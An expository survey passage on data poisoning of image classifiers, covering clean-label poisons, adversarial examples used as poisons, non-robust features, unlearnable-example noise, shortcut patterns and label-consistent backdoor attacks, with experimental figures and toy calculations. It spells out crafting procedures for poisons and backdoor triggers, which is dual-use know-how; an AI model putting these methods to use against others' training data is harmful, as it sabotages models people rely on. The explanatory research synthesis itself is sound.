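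These methods are still the usual reference points. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to clean poisoned training data, takes feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its three representative clean-label attacks. Independent retests and defences have changed assessments of how well these attacks work. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that clean-label methods typically require more computation, more knowledge of the victim's model, or data similar to the victim's.

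The choice of crafting model strongly affected Geiping and colleagues' results. On a benchmark of 100 fixed cases, with a budget of eight levels, poisons computed on four ResNet-18 networks succeeded in 55% of cases when the victim was another ResNet-18 and in 7% when it was VGG11, a network of a different design. When they computed the poisons on a mixture of networks that included VGG11, the success rate against VGG11 rose to 35%.

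## Second view: the perturbation carries real features of another class

A feature-collision poison is an adversarial example with a correct label, which the attacker builds around one chosen test image. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on all test images has no single image to target. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that ordinary adversarial examples lower overall accuracy more than perturbations designed as poison.

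On the second view, adversarial examples and poisoned training images are the same objects used at different times. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photo of a dog until a trained model classifies it as a cat. The photo's effect depends on how it is used and with which label.

| Use of the perturbed dog | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker shows it to the trained model | None | The model answers "cat" |
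| Someone trains a new model on many such images | "Cat" | The new model classifies many unaltered images correctly |
| Someone trains a new model on many such images | "Dog" | The new model misclassifies nearly all unaltered images |

In all three cases, the proposed explanation is that the trained model responds to the cat features in the perturbation, and that a new model learns to connect those features with whatever label the image has.

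### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues gave this idea a precise form. They take two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1, and write a feature as a function f of the input x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that for some ρ above zero

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it still predicts the label after an attacker has done their worst within the perturbation budget:

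E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on average, but an attacker can perturb the inputs to make that average correlation negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

A feature can do very well on the first test and very badly on the second. Suppose a faint pattern separates two classes of small photographs. In one class, each of the 3,072 input values is on average 0.01 above or below its overall mean, in a fixed arrangement, and in the other class the arrangement is inverted. Each value also varies from picture to picture, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody could see a shift of 0.01, which is less than three brightness levels, among so much variation. But a feature that adds up all the values' deviations from their means, with signs that match the pattern,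 averages 30.7 in one class and −30.7 in the other, with a standard deviation of 11.1 in each. Its sign gives the right class for 99.7% of the pictures, and its correlation with the label is 0.94.

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift this sum by 96.4, which takes the first class from an average of 30.7 to −65.7. Pixels in real photographs don't vary independently, so the exact figures would differ. Changing the length of a dog's snout, by contrast, alters fewer input values, but each by far more than eight brightness levels.

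Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, and the simplest loss they consider is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f f(x))]

where w_f is the weight of feature f and b is a constant. The slope of this loss with respect to w_f is minus the correlation between f and the label. Training therefore raises the weight of every feature that correlates with the label, at a rate set by the correlation alone.

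The definition is slightly too broad, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, citing a comment by Goh. Adding a meaningless but easily changed quantity to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. An attacker who reversed that feature would add nothing to the image that helps anyone recognise the other class. To find out whether real photographs contain fragile features that do help, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on them.

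### Pictures that look mislabelled

They took every CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class t, perturbed the image until a normally trained network classified it as t, and labeled it t. To a person, nearly all the images in the new training set look mislabeled. In one version, they chose t at random for each image. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog was labeled "horse".

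They limited the square root of the sum of squared changes to 0.5, instead of limiting the change to each input value to the usual 8/255. If a perturbation of that size is spread evenly over all 3,072 input values, each changes by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, compared with up to 8 under the usual limit.

They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

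| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. When the targets are chosen at random, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

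The 43.7% score is lower but in some ways stronger evidence. In that training set, the visible object consistently predicts the wrong label. Every picture of a visible frog is labelled "horse", while the pictures labelled "frog" show dogs with a frog perturbation. In an unaltered picture of a frog, the network has therefore learned to associate the visible shape with "horse" and the invisible features with "frog". The network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%.

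As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. A small change usually can't alter such a network's prediction, so the perturbed images should contain few fragile features of the target class. A new network trained on the next-class version of these images learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. It gave the shifted class for 65.5% of test images and the correct class for only 5.8%. This shows that aiming a perturbation at a class is not always enough to teach a new network that class.

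With random targets, the same control reached 25.2%, well above guessing, so some information about the target class gets into the images even when the crafting network is robust. Ilyas and colleagues note that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen the target's robust features, and that Goh measured a small amount of test accuracy from this leakage. The 63.3% is therefore not entirely due to non-robust features. This problem affects the next-class version less, because its robust features point strongly to the wrong class.

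The networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with next-class targets on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected separately. So the features aren't quirks of the original test images.

The experiment also bears on transfer between models, which nearly all poisoning depends on. If separately trained models learn the same fragile features, a perturbation that reverses those features in one model should fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images perturbed against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This is only a correlation across five architectures, but it matches the account's prediction.

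Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples work this way, and they cite examples by Nakkiran that carry no such features. Researchers continue to propose other causes, as in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

### Correct labels and foreign features

Fowl and colleagues kept the original labels. They first described the attack in a workshop paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (2021), and then in the published version, which has a slightly different title.

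To make the poison, they perturbed every training image to raise the loss of a frozen model trained on clean data, changing each input value by at most 8/255. They ran 250 steps of projected gradient descent per image, applying random transformations of the kind that victims use in training so that the poison would survive them. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training settings.

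They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on CIFAR-10 images altered in various ways, always with a budget of 8/255, and tested the networks on clean images.

| Alteration of the training images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog, which tries to make the training gradients vanish | 84.24% |
| Gradient matching, adapted to lower accuracy in general | 36.83% |
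| Perturbations that lower the training loss | 19.93% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

Random noise of the same maximum size does little harm, so the direction of the change matters here, as it does when attacking a trained model. Fowl and colleagues computed the poison on a ResNet-18, but it also transferred to four other architectures, which reached between 6.11% and 10.98% accuracy after training on the same images. Only one of the five networks, counting the ResNet-18, beat the 10% expected from guessing. Other methods of making adversarial examples, including the one-step fast gradient sign method, also produced effective poison, but projected gradient descent produced the strongest.

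Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples with correct labels ruins a model, whereas adversarial training protects one because it keeps recomputing the perturbations. If the model begins to connect cat features with the label "dog", the next perturbations will exploit that connection, and further training will remove it. The poisoned images never change, so a model trained on them only has to fit one perturbation per image and can keep using the connection.

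### What the poisoned networks learned

Low accuracy alone is weak evidence for the second view. The perturbations might have kept the network from learning anything, or made the images so unlike natural ones that what it learned was useless on clean data. Fowl and colleagues tested both possibilities.

The networks did learn the poisoned training images, classifying at least 99.94% of them correctly across five architectures. But when Fowl and colleagues gave them the clean originals, accuracy was between 6% and 11%, no better than on images the networks had never seen. The original photographs therefore function as adversarial examples for a poisoned network, because they differ invisibly from the training images and the network usually misclassifies them.

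The errors also followed a pattern. If a network learns from the perturbations that cat features mean "dog", it should classify clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found that the distribution of the poisoned network's predictions for clean images closely matched the distribution of classes that the crafting network had assigned to the perturbed images. When they then perturbed all the images of each class towards one chosen class, the poisoned network's errors on clean images matched those class pairings too.

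Next they kept the poisoned images but replaced each label with the class that the crafting network predicted, so a dog perturbed into a cat was labeled "cat". A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 78.98% of clean images correctly. When they used the crafting network's probabilities for all ten classes as the label, accuracy was 75.69%. With the original labels, it had been 6.25%.

This is higher than the 63.3% and 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, but the experiments differ in several ways. The budget of 8/255 allows a total change more than three times as large. The attack was also untargeted, so it moved each image to whichever wrong class was easiest to reach. That class may often have looked similar to the original one, in which case the visible object would have misled the new network less.

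The relabelling result could also arise because the crafting network's labels carry information about its decision boundary, which a new network might copy even if the images contained no useful features. To test this, Fowl and colleagues labelled photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set with the crafting network's CIFAR-10 predictions, so a picture of a "7" might be labelled "truck". Networks trained on these images reached between 30% and 41% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74% to 79% for networks trained on the relabelled poison.

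They read this as confirmation that the poisoned images contain useful features. The comparison supports them, but 30–41% is well above the 10% expected from guessing, so part of the recovered accuracy may come from copying the crafting network. House numbers may also be poorly suited to copying a classifier of animals and vehicles, in which case the control understates how much of the accuracy comes from copying.

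The relabelling experiment also led Fowl and colleagues to change their conclusion. They wrote in the workshop abstract that learning from adversarial examples is useless for classifying clean ones. In the published abstract, they limited this claim to adversarial examples with their original labels and added that the examples are useful for training when given their adversarial labels.

If a network had learned only a convenient pattern in the poisoned images, unrelated to real classes, it should more or less guess on clean images, where the pattern is missing. There would be no particular reason for its errors to match the crafting network's confusions or for its accuracy to fall below chance. The matching errors and below-chance accuracy are therefore better evidence for real features than the size of the drop in accuracy.

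### Eleven features

A small calculation shows how the same images can help or harm, depending on the label. Suppose there are two classes, one robust feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and ten non-robust features that have a correlation of 0.3 each. With the linear loss above and weights that start at zero, one training step makes each weight proportional to its feature's correlation with the training label, so we can set each weight equal to that correlation.

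The classifier's score for an image is the weighted sum of its features. Multiplied by the true label, the score is positive when the classifier is right. Its average over clean data is the sum, over all features, of the training correlation times the clean correlation. For a classifier trained on natural images this gives

0.5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.15

Together, the ten fragile features contribute more than three times as much as the robust one, although each is weaker. Suppose an attacker reverses all ten in every training image and leaves the robust feature unchanged.

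| Training set | Weight of the robust feature | Weight of each non-robust feature | Mean signed score on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images and labels | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.15 |
| Non-robust features reversed, labels kept | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.25 − 0.90 = −0.65 |
| Non-robust features reversed, labels switched | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 + 0.90 = 0.65 |
| Non-robust features set to match a random target, which becomes the label | 0 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.90 = 0.90 |

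The second row corresponds to the poisoning attack. The classifier learns the robust feature correctly and the ten non-robust features backwards. On clean images the ten outweigh the one, so the classifier is usually wrong and does worse than random guessing. The average would be slightly positive (0.07) with only two non-robust features and slightly negative (−0.02) with three.

The reasoning is similar with ten classes. Perturbed pictures labelled "dog" have lost their invisible dog features, while some pictures with other labels have gained them. The network therefore learns to treat dog features as evidence against the label "dog", and it labels real dogs correctly less often than random guessing would.

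The third and fourth rows correspond to the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Choosing targets at random removes the robust feature's influence, while switching every label makes it point to the wrong class. The calculation therefore gives a higher value for random targets than for switched labels, 0.90 against 0.65, and the measured accuracies have the same order, 63.3% against 43.7%.

The example simplifies in several ways. It gives mean scores, but accuracy also depends on how widely the scores vary and on whether the features err on the same images. The attacker reverses each feature exactly, whereas a real perturbation can push a feature far beyond its natural range and so give it a larger weight. The weights come from a single step, but a network trains until it fits nearly every image and might come to rely on either the robust feature or the fragile ones. A network also computes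 its own features instead of weighting a fixed list.

With only two classes, poisoning and relabelling are exact opposites, so their accuracies must add up to 100% if switching every training label switches every prediction. This need not hold with ten classes, and Fowl and colleagues' accuracies of 6.25% and 78.98% add up to only 85.23%.

### What the perturbation is made of

The example assumes that a perturbation can carry features of a class. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved this for a simple kind of network and worked out what the features are.

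The network sorts inputs into two classes. Its one hidden layer multiplies the input by adjustable weights and shrinks any negative results, and a fixed final layer adds up the outcome. Training takes infinitesimally small steps and continues indefinitely. The strongest assumption is that any two training images x and z are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the sum of the products of their corresponding input values, written ⟨x, z⟩, is close to zero.

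Under these conditions, an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that the trained network has a flat decision boundary. It classifies an input z by the sign of

F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

where xₙ and yₙ are the training images and labels, and the λₙ are positive weights of roughly similar size. The network compares z with every training image, counting resemblance to one class as positive and to the other as negative.

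To move an image across this boundary as efficiently as possible, an attacker moves it at right angles to the boundary, along the direction

u = Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖

So the perturbation towards a target label t is εtu, where ε is now a limit on its total length. It is a faint blend of all the training images, with those of the target class added and those of the other class subtracted. The images are nearly orthogonal, so they don't cancel one another out, even though the blend may look like noise.

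Now someone trains a second network on the perturbed images xₙ + εtₙu, with random targets tₙ as labels. If these images are also nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies, with new positive weights μₙ. The second network classifies z by the sign of

G(z) = Σ μₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ + εtₙu, z⟩ = Σ μₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + ε (Σ μₙ) ⟨u, z⟩

The last term has no tₙ in it because tₙ × tₙ is always 1. The first sum is what the network learns from the visible images and their random labels, and its terms mostly cancel because their signs are random. The second sum is what the network learns from the perturbations, where every image contributes in the same direction. Since ⟨u, z⟩ always has the same sign as F(z), the second sum reproduces the decisions of the network trained on natural data.

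Kumano and colleagues compare how fast the two parts grow. For a test image that slightly resembles all N training images, the part from the perturbations is about √N times larger, which is 100 times for 10,000 images. They conclude that, as the numbers of images and input values grow, the two networks agree with a probability of at least 99.99%, except on certain inputs. This version of the theorem also assumes that the training images' contributions to F(z) don't largely cancel each other out.

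The exceptions are inputs that strongly resemble a few training images but don't weakly resemble many others. A training image is one such input, and its visible part can outweigh the perturbations. So the network can fit a training image of a dog labeled "cat" and still classify new dogs correctly.

Their main result covers random targets. When the labels are always the reverse of the original ones, they need a further assumption, that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on non-robust features. For poisoning, one can work out the simplest case directly. Let the images be exactly orthogonal with equal length R, and let all the weights be equal. The attacker perturbs each image away from its own class, to xₙ − εyₙu, and keeps the label yₙ. The sum of the yₙxₙ is R√N u, so

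G(z) = μN (R/√N − ε) ⟨u, z⟩

The second network makes the same predictions as the first when ε is smaller than R/√N, and the opposite predictions when ε is larger. R/√N is exactly the distance from each training image to the first network's boundary. In this idealised case, the perturbed images therefore begin to work as poison at the same ε that makes them adversarial examples.

### From orthogonal images to real ones

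Real data breaks the orthogonality assumption. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 images can be mutually orthogonal, but the training set has 50,000. The theorem allows some departure from orthogonality, but less as the training set grows. The perturbed images must also be nearly orthogonal, even though their perturbations all lie along one line. This limits the perturbation budget ε to about √(d/N), where d is the number of input values and N is the number of training images. In practice, attackers use budgets that grow with √d regardless of training set size.

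Kumano and colleagues also tested the idea outside these limits, repeating the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with networks close to those in practical use. Accuracy was 77.1% when they drew targets at random from the nine wrong classes and 42.8% when they used the next class as the target. With random targets, perturbations confined to a few pixels still gave 54.9%. This is consistent with the theory, because even a sparse perturbation can contain pieces of the training images, although it hardly looks like a feature of a class.

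The theory makes a stronger prediction for perturbations added to random noise. With enough input values and enough noise images, a network trained on this perturbed noise should agree with the ordinary network on almost any input, even though its training data includes no natural images. On artificial data with 10,000 noise images, accuracy rose from 63% with 100 input values to 99% with 10,000. The effect was much weaker on real data. Networks trained on perturbed noise reached 28–33% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 26–30% on pictures of clothing, and only about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from natural photographs for a network to extract features that work on both. If so, a network may be able to learn useful features from CIFAR-10 perturbations only when they are added to images that resemble photographs.

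*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, drops most of the assumptions. It allows any data distribution, any limit on perturbation size, any length of training and ordinary one-step gradient perturbations. Each perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that shrinks relative to the sum as the number of input values grows. The weights now depend on the image under attack and are larger for training images that resemble it.

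The two networks then classify any input the same way if simplified versions of both networks agree on it and the input lies far enough from each simplified version's decision boundary. Increasing the number of input values always makes these conditions easier to meet. A larger budget, more images and longer training help only up to a point.

In exchange, the hidden layer must be very wide. The required width grows with the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image that square is about 9.4 million, before any other factors, although a width of about 100 was enough in a test with 100 input values. Each weight in such a wide network hardly moves during training, which makes the mathematics tractable but also means that the network barely changes the features it started with. Kumano and colleagues name this as a limit of their result. The features in their theorem are blends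 of raw images, whereas a deep network learns more abstract patterns that adversarial perturbations probably exploit.

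## Third view: any simple pattern tied to the label can replace what the model would have learned

Perturbing training images to lower a model's loss ruins the model trained on them almost as thoroughly as perturbing them to raise it. This suggests that poisoned images don't do their damage only by being adversarial examples, which raise the loss.

On the third view, the network relies on whichever pattern most easily predicts the training labels, and it never learns, or later stops using, the features it would need to classify clean images. This pattern can be an adversarial perturbation, but it can also be unrelated to any real class.

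### Noise that makes images easier to classify

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs that would be useless for training. (They are not the group that developed MetaPoison.) Because a training example with a loss near zero hardly changes the weights, they looked for small changes that bring the loss of every training image close to zero, which they called error-minimising noise. In the notation used earlier, the problem is

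min over θ of the average of [ min over δᵢ of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ], with no entry of δᵢ above ε in size

Adversarial training solves a problem of the same form, except that the inner step maximises the loss. For CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-18 with random weights and train it for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Freeze the network. For each image, take 20 small steps, moving every pixel value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss for the correct label. After each step, bring the noise back within 8/255.
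3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images.

Step 2 is projected gradient descent with the sign reversed. Huang and colleagues stress that the network should train only briefly between noise updates. This is probably because a fully trained network would already classify the images by their visible content, leaving almost no error for the noise to remove.

This noise produced the 19.93% accuracy of a ResNet-18 in Fowl and colleagues' comparison. Three other architectures reached between 18.89% and 29.00% on clean images. When all images of a class shared one noise pattern instead, the ResNet-18 reached 16.42%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its accuracy fell from about 71% to 15% with separate noise for each image and to 4% with shared noise.

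The victim network starts from its own random weights, and its loss on the altered images is high at first. To lower that loss, it has to learn the connection between noise and label, which it learns in place of the picture's content. Huang and colleagues explained the effect by saying that the noise tricks the model into believing there is nothing to learn, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network has to learn this connection.

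They also tried random noise and adversarial noise on the same data, again in both versions.

| Noise added to every CIFAR-10 training image | Separate noise for each image | One pattern per class |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Little effect | Accuracy collapses after about 15 passes through the data |
| Adversarial, 20 steps | Little effect | Accuracy never exceeds about 50%, then falls |
| Error-minimising | Accuracy below 23% | Accuracy below 23% |

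The result for separate adversarial noise seems to contradict the 6.25% accuracy that Fowl and colleagues achieved with adversarial examples. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) suggest that the difference comes from the number of steps, since Fowl and colleagues used 250 instead of 20.

The top right cell bears most directly on the third view. A random pattern contains no features of dogs or cats, but if every dog picture has the same one, it identifies the label perfectly. The network first learned from the pictures and later switched to the patterns. Stopping training before the switch would still have produced a usable model, whereas error-minimising noise worked throughout training.

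### Patterns that a linear model can read

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a very strong correlation between noise and label even when every image has its own noise. Huang and colleagues had seen no explicit correlation in that case. Yu and colleagues separated the perturbations from the images, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained simple models to predict that label from the perturbation alone. They also included perturbations from two other poisoning methods: DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to generate the noise, and neural tangent generalization attacks, which compute it from a mathematical approximation to the training of very wide networks.

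| What the simple model had to classify | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Neural tangent perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial perturbations, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial perturbations, targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These are accuracies on the models' training data. A model with enough weights could fit any labels, but a linear model for CIFAR-10 has about 31,000 weights for 50,000 examples, and it fits only half of the clean images. The perturbations must therefore be much simpler than the images. Perturbations are linearly separable when flat boundaries can divide them by class without error.

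Yu and colleagues tested whether the separability came from the crafting networks, which are piecewise linear because of their usual activation function. They replaced that function with a smoothly curved one, and linear models still fitted at least 92.7% of the new perturbations.

A victim network never sees the perturbation by itself, though. It sees a picture with the perturbation added, and the picture varies far more. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, asked whether the altered images as a whole are linearly separable. They analysed the simplest case, in which each class gets one random pattern that raises or lowers every input value by ε. For N images with d input values each and C classes, they proved that the altered data set is linearly separable with a probability of at least

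1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

The probability approaches 1 as d grows, but the formula guarantees nothing at the size of CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 input values. With 50,000 images, ten classes and a budget of 8/255, it gives a number above zero only if each image has more than about 250,000 input values, about as many as a 290 by 290 pixel colour image.

Zhu and colleagues built a linear classifier without any training, using the ten patterns themselves as its weights. It classified 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly (99.93%), which is better than the guarantee, while a linear model trained on clean images reached 46.53%. As in the earlier sum for adversarial perturbations, the 3,072 small contributions from the pattern add up to about 3.0, while those from the picture mostly cancel.

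Networks trained on such data classify similarly altered images well but clean images poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested five kinds of perturbation, including random patterns and error-minimising noise. Accuracy was at least 99.98% on held-out images with the same alteration, but between 10% and 15% on clean images. When they added half of the full brightness range to every pixel value, which spoils most of a picture's visible content, accuracy on the altered images stayed above 95%. So the networks were relying mainly on the faint pattern rather than on the picture itself.

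### Noise made without a crafting model

Separability might have been a side effect of some other property that caused the damage. To test this, Yu and colleagues generated separable noise from the labels alone, without using a crafting model or the images.

They assigned each class a different corner of a cube in many dimensions. For each image, they drew a random point near its class's corner, turned each coordinate into an 8 by 8 block of identical pixels, and put the blocks together into a picture. They scaled down the picture's values so that its total size was at most that of a perturbation that changes every input value by 6/255, then added it to the image. Two images of the same class get different noise, but a flat boundary separates the noise of any two classes.

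A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this synthetic noise classified 13.54% of clean images correctly, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise, 28.77% for DeepConfuse and 33.29% for the neural tangent attack. Of the attacks compared, only adversarial examples led to a lower accuracy. The noise also worked on other architectures, where accuracy ranged from 10.6% to 28.3%, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

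| Time to alter the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | about 3,500 seconds | over 28,000 seconds |
| Adversarial examples | about 4,100 seconds | over 30,000 seconds |
| Synthetic noise | under 3 seconds | under 3 seconds |

The first two methods ran on a graphics processor, whereas the synthetic noise needed only one core of an ordinary processor.

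Linear separability isn't sufficient for this kind of poisoning, although Yu and colleagues concluded that it is. In one of their own experiments, they drew a separate number for every pixel instead of using blocks. The noise was still generated as separable clusters, but networks trained with the usual random cropping and flipping kept a high accuracy on clean images. Cropping shifts a picture by a few pixels, which scrambles a fine pattern but hardly alters one made of large blocks. The pattern therefore has to remain easy to read after the victim has processed the image. Researchers later found effective noise that a linear model can't separate, so separability isn't necessary either.

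### Why a fitted model drops a good feature

A two-input model fitted by least squares shows why a network can give up a feature that works, even when nobody has altered that feature.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, equally often. The natural feature is x₁ = y + n, where n is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one. The sign of x₁ gives the right label about 84% of the time. With unlimited data, a least-squares fit chooses the weight w₁ that minimises

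E[(y − w₁x₁)²] = (1 − w₁)² + w₁²

The answer is w₁ = 0.5, and the fitted model is right 84% of the time.

Now the attacker adds a second input, x₂, which equals 0.5y in the training data and zero at test time. The fit minimises

E[(y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)²] = (1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂)² + w₁²

Both squared terms are zero when w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, so these weights give the best possible fit. The model gives no weight to the natural feature. On clean test data x₂ is zero, so the score is always zero. The model can only guess, and it is right 50% of the time.

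The natural feature, x₁, is as informative as before, and on average it is twice as strong as the shortcut, x₂. But x₁ is noisy, while x₂ determines the label exactly, so any weight on x₁ would only add error.

In real photographs, the brightness along any given pattern varies a little from picture to picture. Suppose x₂ has natural variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, both in training and at test time. The best weights are then about 0.037 for x₁ and 1.85 for x₂. The model still uses the natural feature x₁ a little, but on clean data the variation in x₂ is unrelated to the label, and its large weight gives it five times the effect of x₁ on the output. Accuracy on clean data is about 58%.

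If the weights start at zero and the model is trained by gradient descent, w₁ at first grows twice as fast as w₂ because x₁ is the stronger signal. At that stage the model still classifies about 84% of clean inputs correctly. Later, the error caused by the noise in x₁ shifts the weight to x₂. Huang and colleagues saw a similar order with random patterns, where the network learned from the pictures before it learned from the patterns.

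So a shortcut brings accuracy down to the level of guessing. To go lower, an attacker has to reverse a feature present in the test data. Suppose x₂ is a natural feature that equals −0.5y in clean data, and the attacker flips it to 0.5y in training. The fit is the same as in the exact case above, with a weight of 2 on x₂, but on clean data the score is −y, so the model is wrong every time.

The CIFAR-10 results differ in the same way, with accuracy a little above guessing for synthetic noise and below it for adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues note that some researchers want unlearnable data to bring accuracy as close to guessing as possible, while others want it as low as possible. Liu and colleagues prefer the first standard, because a network that consistently mistakes one class for another has still learned something about both.

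### Building the data with linear classifiers alone

If linear models can read the noise, a linear model might be enough to design it. Liu and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with a method they call Perturbation-Induced Linearization. It begins by training a linear classifier on the clean images. For each image x with label y, it then looks for a perturbation δ, with no entry above 8/255, that minimises

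0.9 × (the classifier's loss on δ alone, with label y) + 0.1 × (the distance between the classifier's prediction for x − δ and equal probabilities for all classes)

The first term makes the perturbation easy to classify on its own. The second removes from the image whatever the linear classifier could use to recognise the image. Liu and colleagues then subtract δ from the image x and put the result, x − δ, in the training set with its correct label.

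They trained five architectures on the altered data.

| Data set | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after training on altered data | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5–93.5% | 12.8–20.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.6–75.2% | 1.0–2.1% | 1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 36.0–77.0% | 1.4–3.1% | 1% |

The new method took about 41 seconds to alter CIFAR-10, compared with 1,650 for error-minimising noise and 2.5 for the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues. It is slower than the synthetic noise, but its pattern is sturdier. When the victim converted the training images to greyscale, accuracy rose to 89% with error-minimising noise and 83% with synthetic noise, but was 17% with the new method. The first two patterns must therefore consist largely of colour differences.

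To see what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues took clean test images and added to each one a perturbation from a randomly chosen training image. The network predicted the perturbation's class, rather than the picture's, in 96.36% of cases. The figure was 88.49% for the neural tangent attack, but only 17.97% for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. That variant's perturbations don't reliably carry their class over to other images, so the simplest version of the shortcut account doesn't explain it.

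The method doesn't fully separate shortcuts from real features. The linear classifier learned its weights from real photographs, and δ raises its score for the image's own class. Subtracting δ from a picture of a dog lowers the dog score, much as an adversarial perturbation would, so the altered images may contain weak class features in reverse. Liu and colleagues also tested a version in which the linear classifier kept its random starting weights, which held no information about any class. The altered data still ruined the networks, though less completely. When the victim randomly rotated the training images, accuracy was 28% in this version and 18% in the usual one. Real class features may strengthen the poison, but the method works without them.

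Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable data push a deep network towards behaving like a linear model, which is too simple to learn the content of photographs. They call this general explanation linearisation. They measure linearity indirectly, by how much accuracy the network loses under the fast gradient sign method. That attack exploits near-linearity, so they take a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a more linear network.

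A network trained only on altered data has hardly any accuracy to lose, so they trained on mixtures of altered and clean data. When half of the CIFAR-10 training images were altered, an attack of one brightness level lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, from 89.7% to 45.3%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images by 28.0 points. All eight kinds of unlearnable data they tested made the drop larger than it was with clean training, by 9.6 to 25.4 points at that attack strength.

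The measurements are consistent, but they support the explanation only weakly. A network that has learned to use a pattern too faint for people to see must respond strongly to faint changes, so we would expect it to be more vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method whether or not it is close to linear. Liu and colleagues also found that the outputs of such networks respond more strongly to input changes in many directions, but this too shows sensitivity rather than linearity. They have shown that a linear model is enough to design the poison, but a more direct test is needed to establish whether the victim itself becomes linear.

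### Making the natural features harder to use

The trigger in a backdoor attack is a shortcut to one class that the attacker can add to an input at test time. In early backdoor attacks, the altered training images had visibly wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether the attack could work with labels that look right to a person.

The attack failed when it only added the trigger to correctly labelled images. Even with a quarter of a class altered, the trigger worked more than half of the time for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network could recognise these images by their content, so it could fit their labels without relying on the trigger. Unlike in the unlearnable data sets, where every image contains a pattern, most images of the class had no trigger, so the network had to learn the natural features anyway.

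Turner and colleagues therefore made the content harder to use. Before adding the trigger, they perturbed each image adversarially against a separately trained model, within limits that left the label plausible. The natural features now indicated a wrong class, so the network needed the trigger to predict the correct label. The equivalent in the least-squares model with natural variation in both inputs is to increase the noise in x₁, which shifts weight from x₁ to x₂.

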